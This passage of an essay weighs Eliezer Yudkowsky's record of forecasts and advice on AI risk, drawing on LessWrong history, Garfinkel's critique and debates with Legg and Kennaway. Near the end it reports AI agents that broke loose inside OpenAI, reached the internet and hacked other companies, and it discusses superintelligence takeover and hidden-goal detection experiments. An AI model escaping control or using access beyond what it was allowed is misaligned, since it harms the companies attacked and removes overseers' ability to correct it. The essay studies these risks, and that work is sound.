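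Yudkowsky has judged his own teaching too. In 2015 he wrote a preface to the book edition of his blog posts, Rationality: From AI to Zombies, and listed five large mistakes:

- He hadn't realized that the hard part was working out how to practice this way of thinking, and had concentrated on theory.
- He chose big, abstract problems as examples instead of ones from everyday life.
- He wrote too much about rational belief and too little about rational action.
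- He organized the material badly.
- He was openly scornful of ideas he thought stupid, and had come to worry about communities that treat low-status outsiders' views with contempt.

The list doesn't include recruitment. But Yudkowsky explains that he picked the abstract examples because he wanted to help people solve big, important problems, and he now thinks skills are harder to practice on such remote things. This may be the harm Nominull predicted, with the cause affecting his choice of examples even where he never mentioned it. He still believes the posts helped a surprising number of people, though not reliably.

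Less Wrong still covered a mix of topics in 2021, when none of its main topics accounted for more than 30 percent of posts, according to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022). A member of the site's team wrote it after AI posts surged that April, and linked the surge to two alarming essays by Yudkowsky, impressive new AI models, and programs that were bringing new researchers into the field. The team worried that people with other things to contribute would leave, so it promoted older material on rationality and planned to give AI less prominence by default. In effect, it was trying to restore the balance Yudkowsky had wanted thirteen years earlier, without a ban.

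The people who run the site have since embraced the cause. The team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum. Its December 2025 fundraising appeal, available on GreaterWrong, presents much of the year's work as an effort to help humanity come to terms with AI. That work included helping to launch a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The site had almost twice as many users as in previous years. Lightcone expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million, and *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) shows a total of $1,457,155.

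Nobody seems to have published AI's share of posts for 2025 or 2026. The most popular posts still cover a mix of topics. In the list of 2026's top-voted posts that opens with *My journey to the microwave alternate timeline*, three of seven neighboring titles mention AI, and another is about how long caffeine lasts in the body. In the 2025 list that opens with *The Company Man*, a post about awakening ChatGPT appears near one about eating bear fat with honey. These short excerpts from lists ranked by votes can't show what share of all new posts concerns AI. The site tags its posts by topic, so its staff could calculate that share.

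This looks like a success as a recruiting plan, and individual cases fit that view. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, Santiago Cifuentes describes finding the site while looking for material on rationality and reading it without posting from 2023. He has been a research fellow working on the theory of agents since November 2025, though he might have found the field some other way.

It also matters whom the site recruited, and for what. Lightcone claims that ideas from Less Wrong have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which build the technology Yudkowsky fears. Salamon writes of the rationalist community's "tendency to enable AI companies", and hopes that a culture of trusting one's own judgment will help counter it. A survey of people in AI safety and at these companies could ask where they first met these ideas, what they were doing before,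 and whether a friend or a university course would have brought them in anyway.

### Whether the subject harms people or drains them

The evidence supports different conclusions about Yudkowsky's general warning on mental health and his narrower claim about drained enthusiasm, though the two are easy to confuse.

First-hand accounts support the general warning. Under the 2022 post about AI content, a non-technical reader in a rural area wrote that discussion of AI "triggers severe anxiety in me". The reader had hidden the AI tag, was close to blocking the whole site, and saw no way to contribute without risking the family's livelihood. Another reader said that just seeing the material was often extremely upsetting. Part of the first reader's trouble was having nothing to do, much as Yudkowsky had described, but this reader couldn't stop worrying, whereas his outsiders lost interest and drifted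 away.

Salamon writes that she was scared about AI risk "all the time" while running workshops. Many of her colleagues worked sixty hours a week or more, and many instructors had very hard times. At the November 2025 workshop she felt relaxed around the participants, and a fellow instructor reported liking them for the first time "instead of feeling at war". By then, however, CFAR had given up recruiting for AI safety and moved its instructors to very part-time work. Either change, or five years' rest, could explain the relief.

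People in AI safety see enough distress to write guides to coping with it, such as *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* (2025). A guide can't show whether burnout is more common in AI safety than among nurses or climate campaigners, or whether the work attracts people who were already anxious. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's mental health before they enter the field, follow them for several years, and do the same for a similar group who enter another field.

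*Raemon's Shortform* describes a newer problem, in which newcomers submit writing to Less Wrong because they believe they have found a conscious AI. Raemon suspected that chatbots were sending them, and spent twenty minutes asking several where to post such material. All of them suggested Less Wrong. These people may well need help, but a conversation with a chatbot misled them, whereas Yudkowsky's warning was about the idea of Friendly AI.

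His claim that thinking about AI drains enthusiasm for preliminary work holds up less well. If it were true, CFAR should have struggled to get any of that work done. Instead, its staff wore themselves out teaching reasoning habits to strangers. Many did so because they thought it would help with AI, and donors who were also worried about AI funded the work. Perhaps the people who lost enthusiasm never joined. Or perhaps the effect Yudkowsky noticed was real in 2009, when the field was tiny and ignored, and disappeared once there were workshops to run and jobs to apply for.

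The experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers would recruit volunteers who care about both causes, give them all the same flyers about rationality, and tell a random half that the flyers may also help Friendly AI. They would then count how many flyers each group hands out and how many people come back the following week.

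## What his admitted errors say about his later warnings

Recruiting people to work on Friendly AI made sense only if Yudkowsky was right about the danger, and by 2009 he had told his readers that he had spent years being wrong about AI. He thinks those errors taught him caution. Critics think he never lost the habit of making dramatic, overconfident forecasts. Defenders reply that he deserves credit for publicly retracting his mistakes, and that people can judge his arguments without looking at his record.

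### From a personal rule to a worldwide halt

Yudkowsky concluded from his mistakes that he should go no further until he positively knew it was safe. In 2008 he still meant to build a superhuman AI, so he applied this rule to his own project. When readers asked how sure he would have to be, he replied that he wasn't asking for certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what makes an AI Friendly, a mathematical proof that the AI has this property when it starts running, and a theory of what happens when it modifies itself.

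Other people working on AI told him that if he delayed, somebody else would build it first. His rule implies that neither good reasons for hurrying nor a lead over rivals makes it safe to go ahead. If that applies to him, it applies to everybody, so nobody should build a superintelligence until someone can show that it would be safe.

MIRI (2025) considered a world that bans all work on the most advanced AI except a single project under tight international controls, and concluded that by far the most likely outcome "is that we all die".

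The call for a halt also depends on a judgment about timing. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, say they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own that conflict with ours, and that a superintelligence would easily win the conflict. They want development to stop immediately.

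Yudkowsky and Soares haven't softened their position. On the book's first anniversary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's username) called for "all hands on deck". According to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and he has stopped saving for retirement. Yudkowsky once told a reporter that AI had a 99.5 percent chance of killing him.

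These numbers don't follow from the rule. Someone who put the risk at 5 percent could also refuse to go ahead, just as most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing. Yudkowsky's early errors could therefore undermine his near-certainty and still leave a good case for a halt. But the rule isn't enough by itself. One reader pointed out in 2008 that the same reasoning might have delayed the water wheel, since nobody could have proved that it wouldn't lead to disaster. People also need some reason to think AI in particular is dangerous, and for that they must rely on Yudkowsky's judgment or arguments, or on somebody else's.

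### Garfinkel's six examples

In 2008, another reader commented on the post about Yudkowsky's 2002 change of mind, asking how much, "in Bayesian terms", his gross past failures had affected his confidence in his current thinking. The reader found it interesting that someone so open about his failures still wrote as if he had never admitted one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stranger makes startling forecasts. You think he is equally likely to be a good forecaster, whose startling claims come true 60 percent of the time, or a poor one, whose claims come true 10 percent of the time. You would give his next claim a 35 percent chance. If two claims then fail, the chance that he is a good forecaster falls from 50 percent to about 16 percent, and you would give his next claim about an 18 percent chance. If there is an even chance that he has since changed his whole way of thinking, so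 that the old failures no longer count, the chance for his next claim rises to about 27 percent. Most of the dispute is over how far Yudkowsky's later forecasts come from the same habits as his early ones.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the habits had lasted. He was responding to an essay in which Yudkowsky treated extinction as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. He called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said there was about a 50 percent chance that he would later want to correct something.

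The oldest example is from an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty. He guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse". He had long since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, but Garfinkel counted the forecast anyway because it closely resembles the present warning and because Yudkowsky had thought hard about it and planned his career around it.

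Around 2001 the Singularity Institute expected its own AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel quotes this forecast but leaves out the next sentence, which calls it "only a guess" and says it depends on funding. He also cites the institute's claims for Flare, a programming language that would supposedly solve problems no other language realistically could. Yudkowsky's disavowal covers these as well. It doesn't cover a page for would-be programmers that Garfinkel dates to around 2005. On that page, Yudkowsky wrote that his newer theory might let a few brilliant people build the AI. If that date is right, he was still overrating his own theories after the 2002 break.

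The next three examples are more open to dispute. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team finds some deep insights and writes an AI that can reprogram itself, leading to an intelligence explosion without much computing power. He argued partly from the size of the human genome, which is less than a gigabyte, and from the small difference in brain design between humans and chimpanzees. Garfinkel finds these reasons far too weak. Hanson had stressed computing power and accumulated content, and AI has since needed huge amounts of both.

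Garfinkel is less fair to Yudkowsky about speed. He writes in his main text that Yudkowsky treats it as at least plausible that the economy could grow by a factor of 10^20 in not much more than a week. But in a footnote he quotes Yudkowsky as writing that this "doesn't sound right" except at the tail end, after some years of slower progress.

Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the risk of catastrophe at around 50 percent. Garfinkel thinks the arguments made then had too many gaps to support that estimate and depended on the assumption that AI would improve very suddenly. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky relied on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it maximizes expected utility. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has objected that almost any behavior maximizes some utility function, so the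 theorem is of little use in predicting what a future AI will do. Yudkowsky hadn't disowned any of these three positions, and one of his defenders in the comments said Yudkowsky still held them.

Garfinkel's last complaint is that Yudkowsky never publicly took this record into account. The autobiographical posts explain why he was slow to see the danger of AI, but not why he was so confident about dates or his own designs.

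After the discussion, Garfinkel published a list of things he would change. He conceded that he had hardly tried to weigh the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's long head start on the subject, so his main conclusion lacked support. He also said he should have explained how he chose the examples, which were the ones that came to mind after he had read old papers and mailing lists. He said he might drop the 2016 talk, and he narrowed his complaint about the idea of sudden improvement to how much confidence people had placed in it in the 2000s. But he stood by the charge that Yudkowsky is biased toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

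The two forecasts that had clearly failed by 2022 both come from the period Yudkowsky has disowned. The page from around 2005 and the basement scenario are better evidence about him now, because he wrote them after throwing out his old theories.

### What the retractions are worth

One defender compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay, and said he could write a more damaging piece about any other central figure in effective altruism, the movement on whose forum Garfinkel had published. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because few people that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organization to deal with it. The defender's other point is harder to dismiss, because Yudkowsky has published so much since his teens that a search for bad forecasts will turn up more of them than it would for someone who wrote little.

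The closest Yudkowsky came to a reply was a dialogue he published in December 2021, before the essay. He quotes "a certain teenaged futurist", his younger self, who wrote in 1999 that AI would most realistically take off in 2020 and that nanotechnological war would come before 2015. He says that hardly anyone in those circles put probability distributions on forecasts then, and that he hadn't yet read the research on biased judgment. He also thinks his younger self kept a promising future because he was willing to be plainly wrong in a way he noticed, while others protect their dignity with vague ranges. He dislikes it when people fail at something and then argue that nobody else could do better.

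This answers part of Garfinkel's last complaint, since Yudkowsky acknowledges the forecasts and gives reasons for them. It is weaker evidence that his forecasting improved. He has since called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". Not naming years helps him avoid some bad forecasts, but it also gives readers less to judge his accuracy by.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied under Garfinkel's essay that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he thought people mainly need others' judgment to decide which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been far ahead of almost everyone in doing so. Garfinkel answered that this showed Yudkowsky was innovative, which he had never denied, but that by 2022 their community already took AI risk seriously and needed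 to know whether the risk was 5 percent or 99 percent.

Shah explained that the exact figure matters because work to stop a pandemic from ending humanity is useful only if AI doesn't end it anyway. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of doing so, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky second-hand, that work keeps only one ten-thousandth of its value. At 95 percent, Ngo's guess at Yudkowsky's real view, it keeps a twentieth, and at 50 percent it keeps half.

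Ngo preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still listen to him. For example, Yudkowsky might be 90 percent sure of the claims behind a project while everyone else gives them 10 percent. Halving his figure to 45 percent and giving it 30 percent of the weight produces 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10, or 20.5 percent, about twice the others' estimate. Even a heavily discounted estimate from Yudkowsky can change what people should do, though a 30 percent weight is the sort of number Garfinkel was disputing.

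Other people addressed the arguments directly. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the 2025 book, says the only question that matters is whether the book's central claim is correct. The economists and AI developers Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) chose the book as the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom, and objected to its evidence. One commenter replied that many of these arguments have to rest on logic, because the behavior they predict may not appear until systems are very capable. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Clark (2025) quotes in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, agrees that nobody can be certain AI won't cause extinction, but calls the leap from there to "everybody dies" a failure of imagination. Goertzel's objection does not depend on Yudkowsky's past mistakes.

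### Theory before code

Yudkowsky's decision not to write code until he had a theory led to a separate dispute. In 2008 Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, told him the plan was risky. Legg argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI. He also argued that somebody else would probably finish first, because Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. Legg expected the first powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a human's) to decide the outcome, so he wanted to make it as safe as possible.

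Let q be the chance that a careful group gets there first, s the chance that its AI is safe, and r the chance that anyone else's is. The chance of a good outcome is then

qs + (1 − q)r

As an invented example, if q is 1 percent, s is 90 percent and r is zero, humanity has a 0.9 percent chance. If the careful group gives up the race to help its rivals, and this raises r to 2 percent, the chance more than doubles. Legg's advice is better whenever outsiders can make other people's AI somewhat safer.

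Yudkowsky denied that one could add safety to a design. He said that "Do the right thing" was the AI itself, and that other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding basic problems he had found. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that safety is such a small target that a near miss is as bad as a wide one, so r stays at zero. But he granted that nothing was wrong with starting from somebody else's AI design and not deploying it until it was Friendly.

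The formula also helps explain Yudkowsky's later position. If his side has no chance of finishing first and nobody else's AI can be safe, both terms are zero, and the remaining hope is to stop anyone from building AI.

Richard Kennaway made a different criticism in February 2009, in the comments on "...And Say No More Of It". Yudkowsky had warned in the post against swapping a hard problem for an easy one, and Kennaway said that working out the theory first made exactly that swap. Kennaway said that if he had concrete ideas for a strong AI, he would start coding at once and worry about Friendliness only when something worked well enough to make it a serious question. He argued that a complete theory worked out in advance had "no chance of producing any sort of AI".

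Yudkowsky answered that the methods of an internet startup may not suit building a machine that starts out dumber than its makers and ends up smarter. He said plenty of researchers had already tried writing something to see if it worked, and they hadn't got human-level intelligence. Kennaway replied that the failure of hacking didn't mean its opposite would succeed. When someone asked whether he would say the same about physics, he said probably not, because physics has solid theories that make testable predictions, and AI had hardly any.

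### What has happened since

Kennaway was closer to the truth about how to get capable AI. Today's systems come from large-scale training, in which a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a neural network until it performs well on huge amounts of data and practice problems. Developers learned what worked largely by trying it, without a full theory of intelligence. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

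But Kennaway also wanted to leave safety until a system worked well enough to make it a serious question. Systems now work that well, and safety researchers don't have a solution ready. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, expects better grading of AI behavior to help for the next few generations of models. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and hopes that AIs will work out the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers continue at full speed, and wants them to pause work on better algorithms until security and safety catch up.

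Christiano's view is closer to Legg's picture than to Nesov's, because Christiano thinks partial measures can improve the odds. It also gives people a reason to worry that doesn't rest on Yudkowsky's forecasting record, though 50 percent is far below 99.5. The view isn't fully independent of Yudkowsky, since he did much to start the field.

Legg was right that a small group working on theory wouldn't be first. We still don't know whether r can rise far enough. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes a disagreement between the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil over how much it matters that current AIs mostly "seem to be pretty nice". Yudkowsky and colleagues point instead to AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents show that ordinary training doesn't yet make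 AI reliably obedient, but not whether better training could or what a far more capable system would do.

The basement scenario has held up poorly, since the leading systems need vast computing power and large companies. The intelligence explosion itself looks more plausible than when Garfinkel wrote. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic has warned investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a report by the testing organization METR led many people to revise their forecasts, though he also notes many skeptics. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. If an intelligence explosion does happen, Yudkowsky will have been right about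 its speed, but wrong about where it would happen and what equipment it would need.

To settle how reliable Yudkowsky is, someone would have to collect all his testable predictions since 2003, selecting them without knowing how they turned out, and compare their accuracy with that of predictions Hanson, Legg and Christiano made in the same years. Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence against him, because he mostly predicts what a superintelligence would do, and nobody has built one.

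Yudkowsky's later arguments need to be tested separately from what he believed in 1999. Researchers could give models hidden goals, ask another team to find and remove them, and repeat the exercise with each more capable generation. If the team succeeds more often as the models improve, Legg's strategy has a chance, but if it succeeds less often, that would support a halt.
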